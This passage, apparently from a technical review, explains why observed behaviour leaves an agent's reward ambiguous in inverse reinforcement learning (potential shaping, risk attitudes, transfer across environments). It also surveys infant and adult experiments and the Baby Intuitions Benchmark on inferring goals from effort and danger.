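where $s'$ is the next state. Researchers call this potential shaping. It works like a toll that charges a walker for every metre climbed and refunds the charge for every metre descended. The toll changes the cost of each step, but it adds the same amount to every route between the same two places. In the formula, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it loses on leaving it, and the total for every path from $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. (If the recording has an end, the potential there must be zero.) Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best.

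If we ignore discounting, we can turn the dangerous tile into a pleasant flower by setting the potential to −10 until the figure has passed the tile or the flower, and to 0 afterwards. This adds 10 at the tile, which cancels the penalty, and 10 at the flower. On the third route, it has to add 10 to some stretch of bare floor, which the watcher had ruled out.

Shaping is also the only ambiguity for a soft-optimal agent, which chooses with exactly the probabilities of the maximum-entropy model. At rationality 1, these are proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is calculated assuming that the agent's later choices follow the same rule. In Rust's version of the model, such an agent makes no mistakes. If the watcher knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, two reward functions lead to the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this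 result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for the economists' model in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for the maximum-entropy model in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

The proof is short. Let $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ be the soft value of a state. Then

$$\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,E[V(s')].$$

If two rewards give the same policy, the first equation implies that their $Q$ values differ only by a function of the state, which we write as $-\Phi(s)$. The soft values differ by the same amount, so by the second equation the rewards differ by $\gamma E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$. The same steps in reverse show that shaping leaves the policy unchanged.

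Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. On a floor of 100 tiles with four possible moves, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four moves add up to 1 on each tile. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each tile, which correspond to the values of the states. Behaviour shows how good each action is compared with the others, counting all its consequences, but not how much of the reward comes immediately and how much comes later.

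Wrong assumptions about the world or the agent add further errors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that inferred rewards can include the effects of an agent's beliefs and constraints, as when a watcher mistakes a solid block for a dangerous tile. It also notes that adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only if episode length is controlled. In the berry film, adding 2 to the reward for each step would make walking rewarding, giving the figure a reason never to reach the berry.

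Errors about discounting matter too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that behaviour under one discount factor leaves the reward too ambiguous to guarantee a good policy under another. Some agents do not discount by a constant factor. For example, a person may plan to start saving next month, then change their mind when next month comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that if the agent foresees its own changes of mind, its behaviour still fixes the reward up to a kind of shaping, but the formula differs from the one for constant discounting.

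### Places the agent never goes

These results describe what a watcher could learn from the agent's full policy, but recordings contain only what the agent did. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved the corresponding result for recordings that include actions, in worlds where states and actions can vary continuously. Two rewards produce the same distribution of recordings exactly when they differ by potential shaping, plus any changes to the rewards of states and actions that the agent has no chance of encountering.

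A soft-optimal agent gives every available action some probability, so on a tiled floor its chance of stepping on a tile is zero only if it cannot reach that tile. A watcher therefore can't learn anything about a garden behind a locked gate. The figure does cross the dark tile on one trip in 3,000, so a watcher with unlimited recordings can count the crossings. If the danger is large, this takes a great many recordings, since with a penalty of 20 the figure crosses only about once in 66 million trips.

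An agent that always takes the best action leaves much more of its reward undetermined. As in the maximum-margin example, any penalty above 2 fits its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewards in the places such an agent could visit but doesn't can vary greatly, as long as leaving its usual route never becomes worthwhile. A little randomness in the agent's actions therefore makes its reward easier to infer. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people compare pairs of recordings. If people make more mistakes when two recordings are nearly equal in value, their error rate shows how far apart the values are, whereas perfect comparisons show only which is better. In both cases, the watcher has to know the exact form of the randomness, which is a strong assumption about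 real people and animals.

### When the ambiguity matters

Many uses of an inferred reward do not require the true one. By Skalse and colleagues' criterion, an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer. Shaping is harmless if the purpose is to find the best policy in the same environment. A robot trained to fetch the berry would learn to take the long route with either the flower reward or the tile reward. Training a new agent in this two-route world therefore can't test whether a system has learned that the tile is dangerous.

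The logarithm of the policy, $\log\pi(a|s)$, only restates the agent's habits, but it is still a useful reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain that it is one of the rewards that shaping allows. They prove that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It also correctly predicts how a soft-optimal agent will behave if someone removes one of its options. It can fail, however, for the bricked-up doorway, where the option remains but no longer leads to the same place.

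A reward that fits in one environment can fail badly in another when chance is involved. Suppose the figure slips on a tenth of its crossings of the dark tile, and that it carries on to the berry whether it slips or not. The three rewards below all have an average of −10 per crossing, so they lead to the same behaviour. They disagree once the tile gets wetter and the figure slips half the time:

| Reward for crossing the tile | Average with 10% slips | Average with 50% slips |
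|---|---|---|
| −10 on every crossing | −10 | −10 |
| −100 for a slip, 0 otherwise | −10 | −50 |
| +80 for a slip, −20 otherwise | −10 | +30 |

The last reward gives the figure a positive value for slipping. An agent trained on it would avoid the tile when it is dry and head for it when it is wet.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for a true reward and two environments with different transition probabilities. For every action whose consequences differ between the two, one can choose any average reward in the second environment, and some reward function will produce it while perfectly fitting the behaviour in the first.

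This result depends on allowing the reward to vary with what happens after the action. If crossing the tile must have the same reward whether or not the figure slips, only the first row of the table is left. But that assumption may be wrong, since slipping may well be what hurts. Even with this restriction, the gains and losses from potential shaping can fail to cancel in the second environment, because the term $E[\Phi(s')]$ depends on the transition probabilities of the first.

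### Timidity and danger

A risk-neutral agent cares only about its average total reward, so it avoids a tile that deducts 10 on every crossing exactly as much as one that deducts 100 on a tenth of crossings. Many agents are not risk-neutral. An agent's risk attitude is how it weighs a gamble against a sure outcome with the same average, and an observer who gets this attitude wrong will misjudge how dangerous a tile is.

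For example, suppose that a slip really costs 51 and happens on a tenth of crossings. The figure is timid, and once its total falls below −5, every further unit of loss counts double. (The total leaves out the berry, which the figure gets either way.) Crossing without a slip gives −3. Crossing with a slip gives −54, which counts as −103. The average is

$$0.9\times(-3)+0.1\times(-103)=-13.$$

The long route is still worth −5. These values are the same as those for a risk-neutral figure that loses 100 when it slips, so the two figures behave identically. A watcher who assumed risk neutrality would estimate the loss from a slip at nearly twice its true size.

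Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, propose a model that represents what the agent wants and its risk attitude separately. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$E\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where the utility function $U$ converts the total reward into its worth to the agent. $U$ always increases. If it is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If it flattens as the total rises, the agent is risk-averse, and if it steepens, the agent seeks risk.

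When every action has a certain result, $U$ makes no difference, because the path with the largest total also has the largest utility. We could therefore tell the timid figure from the risk-neutral one facing a worse tile by making the tile so slippery that the figure always slips, and lengthening the detour to 70 steps. The timid figure, if it chooses the better route, will cross for a total of −54. The risk-neutral figure would get −103 by crossing, so it will take the detour.

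The model also allows an agent's choices to depend on how much it has already gained. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they already have €1,000 and to take the sure money if they have nothing. The usual IRL models do not allow this, because their policies depend only on the current state.

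To test whether people choose this way, they asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step decision problem with money as the reward. The participants had complete information about the problem and answered for different amounts already won. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount. This is some evidence against models that ignore past gains, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. It is weaker evidence for this particular model, since people could take their winnings into account in other ways.

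Lazzati and Metelli then show that behaviour does not, in general, fix $U$ even when the watcher already knows the reward function. They construct pairs of utility functions that fit the same behaviour but have no best policy in common after the transition probabilities change, and other pairs that have none in common after the rewards change. Imitation can fail even in the original environment, because a policy that is almost perfect for one utility function can fall short by at least 1 for the other, where 1 is the largest reward available in a single step. These constructed cases show that such problems can occur, but not how often they do in practice.

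Their computer experiments show roughly how weakly behaviour constrains the utility function. One of their algorithms, TRACTOR-UL, starts with a guess at $U$ and computes how an agent with that utility function would behave. It then raises the utility of totals that the person reached more often than the modelled agent did, lowers the others, and repeats. With one participant's answers in a single environment, it worked best with very large adjustments (a step size of 100). The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that so many utility functions fit the answers that precise steps were unnecessary. In simulations with several environments, much smaller steps could work best because fewer functions fitted.

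They also prove that $U$ becomes unique if the watcher sees all the best policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. No real set of recordings comes close to that. They leave open the problem of inferring the reward and the risk attitude together, which the watcher of the berry film needs to do.

### Narrowing down the reward

Recordings from several environments can also narrow down the reward itself. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ enough or the agent has a different discount factor in each.

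*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. With $n$ states, each environment leaves $n$ free numbers, so two leave $2n$. Since the reward must be the same in both, these numbers must satisfy a set of linear equations. The reward is fixed up to a constant when the matrix of these equations has rank $2n-1$, leaving only one free number. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how the remedy fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way.

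This is why the films with longer detours could not show whether the figure liked the flower or disliked the tile, however many lengths the watcher tried. Picking the flower would show which, because a figure that disliked the tile would keep taking the long route, while one that liked the flower would take the short route on 88% of trips. The method assumes that the agent wants the same things in both environments. That is reasonable for a figure that has just lost its flower, but less so for a person filmed first on the way to work and then on holiday.

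Economists more often use an anchor, an action whose reward they already know. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Kang proves that one anchor in each state is enough. The logarithms of the choice probabilities show how much better or worse every action is than the anchor. The anchor's known reward then gives an equation with only one solution for the value of each state. Once the watcher knows the values, they can calculate the remaining rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is also enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, without knowing the reward of any single action.

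Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences. This is a good defence when the aim is to predict behaviour in the same environment, but an estimate of what the tile is worth depends on the anchor being right. A watcher who wrongly fixes the flower at zero will conclude that the tile is worth −10.

Other methods restrict the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL requires the reward to depend only on the state, and each action to always have the same result in a given state. Kang adds two more conditions: the possible moves must connect the states well enough, with recordings that cover them, and training must reach an exact equilibrium. If any of the four fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. Even a state-only reward wouldn't settle the two-route film, since being at the flower and being on the tile are both states.

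Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward that fits the behaviour of agents whose wants change over time. These changes add to the ambiguity because the reward can differ at every step. In one method, they assume that the reward changes rarely. The method works backwards from the end of the recordings and starts a new period whenever a single reward can no longer explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes. In the other method, they assume that all the rewards are combinations of a few features and look for the smallest set of features.

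They tested the first method on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid, whose reward changed five times in 50 steps. Given the agent's exact policy, the method found all five changes. When it had only recordings, it needed 8 million to find all five, and with 200,000 it found about one. The agent's true reward satisfied the assumption, so the method needed this much data even in favourable conditions.

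They tested the second method by moving the inferred rewards to grids with barriers or with "sticky" squares that were hard to leave. They then measured how probable the resulting policies made the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. The scores are log-likelihoods, so closer to zero is better:

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
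| Reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

In the grid with barriers, both older methods did worse than keeping the old policy, although all the rewards were inferred from the agent's exact behaviour in the original grid. The comparison puts maximum-entropy IRL at a disadvantage, because it had to fit a fixed reward to behaviour driven by a changing one. The new method did well because the simulated agent's reward really did depend on only two features, home and water.

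A preference for simple rewards can rule out some explanations of the berry film, such as a mildly pleasant flower combined with a mildly dangerous tile. It can't settle whether the flower alone or the tile alone is the right explanation, because each involves exactly one special object.

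## How do people infer what an agent wants from the dangers it accepts?

If the figure in the berry film had walked around a deep hole instead of a dark tile, few viewers would wonder whether it was really heading for a pleasant flower, because people already know that falling into a hole is dangerous. If it had jumped over the hole to reach the berry, the same knowledge would lead viewers to conclude that it wanted the berry badly. Psychologists have studied how early in life people reason like this and what they need to know beforehand.

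### Rewards and costs

According to a proposal that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues made in 2016, called the naive utility calculus, people assume that agents weigh what a goal is worth against what it takes to reach it. In symbols, an agent chooses the action $A$ and goal state $S$ with the highest utility

$$U(A,S)=R(S)-C(A),$$

where $R$ is the reward of the goal and $C$ the cost of the action. An observer who can judge the costs can then work backwards to the rewards with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning.

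Infants can't say what they expect an agent to do, so researchers measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, a film repeats until the infant looks away for two seconds or has watched for a minute in total. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) showed twenty infants an agent leaping over tall barriers until the infants lost interest, then showed them a much lower barrier. The infants looked for 16.2 seconds on average when the agent still jumped high, and for 11.4 seconds when it made a lower jump. The high jump was the more familiar movement, so novelty doesn't explain the result. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar difference, 19.7 seconds against 14.1, when a team that included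 Liu repeated the experiment over video calls with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months.

Psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists the main possibilities: infants may have expectations about agents in particular, they may respond to visual features of the films, or they may be trying to explain what surprised them.

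In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants judge how much an agent values a goal by the effort it will make to reach it. An animated agent jumped a low barrier to reach one character but turned back from a medium barrier. For a second character, it jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a tall one. When both characters later stood on level ground at equal distances, infants looked longer if the agent went to the first. Experiments that replaced the barriers with ramps or gaps gave the same result. Across all 80 infants, looking time averaged 27.0 seconds when the agent went to the first character and 21.6 seconds when it went to the second. The agent had approached and refused each character equally often, so the infants could not have worked out its preference by counting visits. The researchers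 left open whether infants weigh risk in the same way as effort.

### Jumps over deep and shallow trenches

Danger is hard to separate from effort. Widening a gap makes the jump more tiring and a fall more likely. Deepening it makes a fall worse without changing the effort or the chance of falling. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) therefore kept the trenches the same width and varied only their depth. The agent's jumps were physically identical and always succeeded.

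Experiment 1 began with a ball rolling into three trenches. It stayed whole in the shallow one, broke into five pieces in the medium one and shattered into a hundred in the deep one. The infants then watched the agent with two characters. For one character, the agent jumped the shallow trench but backed away from the medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium trench but backed away from the deep one. In the test, the trenches were removed and the agent went to each character in turn.

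The 32 infants, about thirteen months old, looked for an average of 24.6 seconds when the agent chose the character it had risked less for, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the other. If infants had no expectation either way, a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time (p = .039). On its own, this is fairly weak evidence, and the researchers had not predicted which choice would hold the infants' attention longer.

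Experiment 2 tested whether infants expect agents to avoid danger. Thirty other thirteen-month-olds saw the same falling ball, then watched the agent jump trenches of medium depth to reach two identical characters. In the test, one character stood behind a shallow trench and the other behind a deep one. The infants looked for 26.5 seconds when the agent jumped the deep trench and 21.6 seconds when it jumped the shallow one. When a star wiggled above each trench with no agent present, the infants looked longer at the shallow one, so a general preference for looking at deep trenches does not explain the result.

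The infants' interest in the deep jump fits surprise better than nervousness. Liu and colleagues checked for nervousness in the first part of Experiment 1, where the agent faced one trench at a time. Infants were equally attentive whatever the depth, and whether the agent jumped or backed away. They preferred to watch the deep jump only when the agent could have chosen a safer one. Whether they were surprised or nervous, the infants must have regarded the deep trench as worse.

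### What the infants had to go on

The shattering ball in Experiment 2 came close to labelling the danger, because infants might have learned during the experiment that deep trenches go with loud noises and broken things. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 2 with a soft ball, which squashed on landing and then sprang back into shape. The 42 infants, aged 12 to 15 months, watched at home over video calls and again looked longer at the deep jump (22.4 seconds against 17.6).

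Infants therefore don't need to see anything break to expect an agent to avoid a deep trench. The soft ball may still have helped them, since it squashed more in deeper trenches, and the researchers accept that infants may dislike seeing this. Experiment 3 left out the harder task from Experiment 1, so all the evidence that one-year-olds infer a goal's value from danger comes from films that opened with a ball breaking.

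In Experiment 1, the agent made a pleased "Mmmm!" before each jump and a reluctant "Hmmm" before backing away. Each character was paired with one "Mmmm!" and one "Hmmm", so the sounds did not show which character the agent preferred. The researchers also varied the order of events, the side with the deeper trench and which character the agent risked more for, so that any preference infants had for a colour or a side would cancel out across the group.

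This balancing did not cover trench depth. The agent always sounded pleased at the shallow trench and reluctant at the deep one, so infants could have learned from its voice that deep trenches are bad. Experiments 2 and 3 avoid this problem because the agent jumped only medium trenches before the test and made the same sound each time.

Even a silent version of Experiment 1 would reveal a good deal. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the total costs of jumping the shallow, medium and deep trenches, and let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the rewards of reaching the two characters. If backing away is worth zero and the agent chooses well, its four choices imply

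$$c_1<R_A<c_2<R_B<c_3.$$

Backing away serves here as what economists call an anchor, an action whose reward the observer already knows. An observer who knew nothing about falling could infer from the four clips that the agent prefers the second character and finds deeper trenches worse.

An infant could infer the preference from just two of the clips, without any idea of danger, because the agent refused to jump the medium trench for one character but jumped it for the other. Liu and colleagues considered this explanation and report further analyses against it, but the design does not rule it out. The 2017 experiments on effort have the same structure.

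In Experiments 2 and 3 the agent never refused a trench before the test, so the infants could not have learned from its behaviour that deep trenches were bad. They must have got that idea from the ball or already had it. They expected the agent to avoid a danger that they already recognised, which is different from discovering a danger by watching someone avoid it. To test for discovery, researchers would need a hazard that infants could not recognise by sight or from experience, such as a purple patch of floor. An agent would repeatedly walk around the patch, and researchers would then test whether infants were surprised when it crossed the patch even though an equally short way around was open.

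Infants have several ways to learn about drops that a system trained only on recordings would lack, because it has no body. Many infants start to walk at around twelve months, and their experience of crawling and walking affects how they behave at an edge. Liu and colleagues suggest that infants may also learn from losing their footing, or from how their caregivers react when they do.

### Ten-month-olds and repeat experiments

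If infants learn about danger by moving around, younger ones should do worse. Liu and colleagues repeated all three experiments with 102 ten-month-olds in total, most of whom were probably not yet walking. The table gives average looking times in seconds. In Experiment 1, the "surprising" event is the agent choosing the character it risked less for. In the other two, it is the deep jump.

| Experiment | Age | Infants | Surprising event | Other event | Significant? |
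|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 months | 32 | 24.6 | 21.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 months | 32 | 19.5 | 19.2 | No |
| 2 | 13 months | 30 | 26.5 | 21.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 months | 30 | 25.0 | 20.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 12–15 months | 42 | 22.4 | 17.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 months | 40 | 16.0 | 18.2 | No |

In the laboratory, the ten-month-olds expected the agent to avoid the deep trench, but they did not in the online version with the soft ball. The two age groups' responses to the jumps differed reliably when Experiments 2 and 3 were pooled (p = .015), but not in Experiment 1, even though only the older group's result was significant there. The ten-month-olds' responses in Experiment 1 also did not differ reliably from those of the ten-month-olds who had watched jumps over wider gaps in 2017. The claim that infants understand effort before danger is therefore plausible but not well established.

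The original group successfully replicated its finding in Experiment 3. No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments on trench depth, and independent studies of the simpler idea that agents prefer goals that are easier to reach have given mixed results.

In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) at Central European University showed ten-month-olds an agent that could jump either a low wall or a high wall to reach one of two identical bananas. Twenty-four infants saw the films with sound and 24 without, and neither group looked reliably longer at the high jump. The researchers suggest that infants may have explained the high jump by assuming the banana behind the high wall was better. As with the flower and the tile, when an agent chooses the option that seems to involve more effort or danger, the effort or danger may be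 smaller than it looks, or the reward may be larger.

Older infants did somewhat better. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, tracked the eyes of 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months while an agent was about to set off towards one of two balls. The infants spent 61% of their looking time at the balls on the nearer one, which was reliably more than half. When the balls were removed, leaving only two doorways, they spent 54% on the nearer doorway, which was not reliably more than half. However, a direct comparison gave no evidence that the two figures differed. The infants may also have looked longer at the nearer ball because they stopped searching at the first one they came to. In *Better Together*, fourteen-month-olds looked longer when an agent took the less efficient of two ways to the same goal, at 10.3 seconds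 against 8.1.

Larger studies would be useful. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that many laboratories tried to reproduce a well-known finding that infants prefer characters who help others up a hill. They found evidence against the preference, and the paper concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later or does not exist.

### Adults and older children

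Adults and older children can give graded answers, which show how strongly they connect danger with value. In *What Could Go Wrong*, Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) tested 108 adults and 36 children aged six and seven with similar trenches, from one to seven units deep. They defined danger as how bad failure would be for the agent, reward as how good reaching the goal would be, and physical cost as the effort of the action. They treated risk, the probability of success, as separate and did not vary it.

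The table shows how much the average answer changed, on a 100-point scale, for each extra unit of depth. The last row instead shows the change for each extra step on a seven-step scale of liking.

| Question | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| How happy is the agent while jumping? | −6.0 | −7.0 |
| How happy would it be if it fell in? | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| How likely is it to choose the shallower of two trenches? | +12.1 | +12.7 |
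| How much does it like an object, given the trench it jumped to get it? | +2.8 | −1.5 (not significant) |
| How deep a trench would it jump, given how much it likes the object? | +11.8 | +7.0 |

Both groups predicted well-ordered behaviour when they knew the dangers and the rewards. Inferring rewards from dangers was much harder. Adults' estimates of how much the agent liked the object rose by only about 11 points from the shallowest jump to the deepest, whereas their estimates of the deepest trench it would jump rose by about 71 points from the least liked object to the most liked.

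This fits poorly with the idea that people understand each other by running a model of planning in reverse, since the same model should work in both directions. Gjata and colleagues suggest that reversing the model may be harder or noisier than running it forwards. They also point out that people can have many reasons to value an object, and participants may have considered what it looked like or why it was behind the trench. Some children may have reasoned that somebody put it there to keep the agent away. Others may have thought the question was about how the agent felt about the whole situation.

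Surprisingly, thirteen-month-olds appeared to make an inference that six-year-olds did not, possibly because the tasks differed. Infants only had to tell which of two characters the agent preferred, after seeing it accept a trench for one and refuse the same trench for the other. The children rated a new object each time on a continuous scale. The infant result also rests on one experiment with 32 participants, so it may be less reliable than it looks.

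Participants' answers depended more on the depth of the trench than on their own ratings of how the agent would feel about it, though Gjata and colleagues warn that the study was not designed to separate the two effects. If the finding holds, people may judge danger mainly from the physical scene. That would work for an agent that falls as people do, but it would lead them to overestimate the danger to a bird.

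### How danger might enter the calculation

Both studies of trench depth end with the same two possibilities. Observers might simply subtract a penalty $D(A)$ for dangerous actions:

$$U(A,S)=R(S)-C(A)-D(A).$$

Or they might consider each state $S_i$ that the action could lead to, including a fall, and weight its reward by its probability:

$$U(A,S)=\sum_i P(S_i|A)\,R(S_i)-C(A).$$

As an example of the second version, suppose that a jump takes one unit of effort and fails one time in ten, and that a fall does 10 units of harm in a shallow trench and 100 in a deep one. A goal worth 5 units justifies the shallow jump, which has an expected value of $0.9\times5-0.1\times10-1=2.5$, but not the deep one, which has an expected value of −6.5. If the agent jumps the deep trench anyway, and chooses well, its goal must be worth more than 12.2. An observer who thought the agent could not fall would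 conclude only that the goal was worth more than 1. The agent in the films never falls, so the observer has to get both the chance of falling and the harm from some other source.

The two versions make the same predictions in the trench experiments, where only depth changes, but they differ in new situations. If the edge of the trench were icy, an observer using the second version could work out that the jump had become more dangerous, because a fall was now more likely. An observer using the first version couldn't calculate the new penalty and would have to learn it separately. Liu and colleagues note that the second version requires infants to imagine events that never happen, and psychologists still disagree about how that ability develops.

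A computer model could help to compare the two versions, but nobody appears to have published one run on the trench-depth films. In 2017, Liu and colleagues built a Bayesian model for effort and compared it with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards or particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for all their findings and the earlier ones they considered. *AGENT* (2021), a set of test videos for machines, includes a similar task in which an agent crosses an easy obstacle to reach its less preferred object but gives up at a harder one. This task also varies how hard the obstacle is to get past, not how much harm failing would cause.

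## Can machines infer goals from video?

Researchers can compare infants and machines directly by showing them the same films. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a large set of silent animations for this purpose. Each shows a simple shape moving around a grid seen from above, much like the figure in the berry film.

### Eight films and a test

The watcher first sees eight familiarisation films, in which an agent behaves consistently. A test film follows, in an expected or an unexpected version. The unexpected version usually looks more like the first eight films, so a watcher that only compares pictures should get the answer wrong. There are six tasks:

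- **Preference:** The agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the unexpected film, the agent goes to the old place and so reaches the other object.
- **Several agents:** One agent keeps choosing the same object. In the test, either this agent or a newcomer goes to the other object. Only the first agent's change of mind should be surprising.
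- **Inaccessible goal:** The agent goes to the object it had previously passed over. In the expected film, walls now surround its favourite. In the unexpected film, nothing is in the way.
- **Efficient agent:** The agent walks around a wall to reach an object. In the unexpected film the wall has gone, but the agent still makes the detour.
- **Inefficient agent:** One agent has made detours around walls, and another has made the same detours around nothing. Both now make a needless detour, which should be more surprising from the first.
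- **Instrumental action:** The agent uses a key to remove a green barrier around an object. In the unexpected film, it fetches the key although no barrier is in the way.

None of these tasks includes a hazard. The walls block the agent but do not hurt it, so the benchmark can show whether a system infers what an agent wants, but not whether it infers what the agent is avoiding.

The eight films in the preference task fit both an agent that likes the object and one that likes that corner of the grid. Gandhi and colleagues count the object as correct because infants do. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys changed places, they looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy. A machine that chooses the place therefore lacks an assumption that people bring to the films, even though its answer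 fits all eight.

Machines get some help with this assumption from 28,000 background episodes, all showing expected behaviour, which they can learn from before the test. In 10,000 of these episodes, an agent keeps choosing the same object while the objects' positions vary. Both objects are right beside the agent in those episodes, but in the test it has to cross the grid, so a machine must combine what it has learned about preferences with what it has learned about routes.

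### Infants against three networks

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks. Each compresses the eight films into a summary of the agent, then uses this summary and the current frame of the test film to predict what comes next. Two of the networks use behaviour cloning, so they receive the agent's actions as well as the frames. The third receives only frames and predicts the next frame. A network's "surprise" is its largest prediction error during the test film. An answer is correct if this error is larger for the unexpected version, so guessing would score 50%.

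The researchers did not test the usual inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods, because these require trying out policies in the environment, and the benchmark allows only observation.

All three networks had learned the background tasks well, but none passed the preference task. Two scored about 48% and usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored 26%, well below chance, because it had linked the agent to a place. All three scored at least 95% on the efficient-agent task. That task has only one object, so a network can pass it by learning that agents take short routes, without working out what any particular agent wants.

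Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then showed a selection of the films to 58 eleven-month-olds over video calls (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). The infants completed 288 sessions, each covering one task. They looked reliably longer at the unexpected film in only two tasks, preference (p = .049) and efficient agent (p = .008). The preference result is only just under the usual .05 threshold, but an earlier round with 26 infants gave a similar one (p = .040).

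In the other four tasks, the infants did not reliably look longer at either version. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons. The newcomer may have been interesting in itself, the rearranged walls may have looked like a different room, and infants who had never handled the key may not have understood what it did.

The researchers also compared the pattern of surprise across all six tasks. The networks differed from the infants by between 0.30 and 0.49, where 0 is a perfect match. An imaginary watcher that found both versions of every task equally surprising would have come closer, at 0.14. This comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because in most tasks the infants were about equally surprised by both versions. The networks' failure on the preference task is more informative, because that is where they and the infants clearly disagreed.

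### What two better systems knew in advance

Later systems did better on the benchmark, with different amounts of help. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a video to any other. Its input was only the frames, not the actions. During training it had to predict the agent's next position as well as the next frame, so the training data identified which shape was the agent.

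In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) used inverse planning instead. The table gives each system's percentage of correct answers and shows whether the infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected film.

| Task | Infants | Cloning network 1 | Cloning network 2 | Frame predictor | Video transformer | Bayesian model |
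|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Yes | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| Several agents | No | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | No | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent | Yes | 96.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Inefficient agent | No | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action | No | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 |

The transformer's 82% on preference is the best evidence here that a network can infer an agent's goal mostly by learning to predict video. It did almost as well after one familiarisation film as after eight, and relied mainly on the agent's first or last step. Inferring what an agent wants from so little footage is reasonable if agents never change their minds, as in this benchmark, but it would work badly for a person who sometimes chooses tea and sometimes coffee.

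The network scored 93% on instrumental actions without learning that the key removes the barrier. Hein and Diepold examined the frames it predicted and found that the key usually vanished at the first step, before the agent had touched it. The green barrier often vanished near the end, even though the agent hadn't used the key. In the background films, the key was always beside the agent and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached its goal. The network had learned when these things usually happen, which was enough to get most answers right.

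The Bayesian model keeps two estimates for each agent: how likely it is to choose each object, and how efficiently it moves. At first, every object is equally likely to be the favourite. If there are two objects and the agent has gone to the blue one eight times, the probability that it will do so again is

$$\frac{8+1}{8+2}=0.9.$$

If the agent then goes to the red object, the model rates the film as implausible, because it had given that action a probability of only 0.1.

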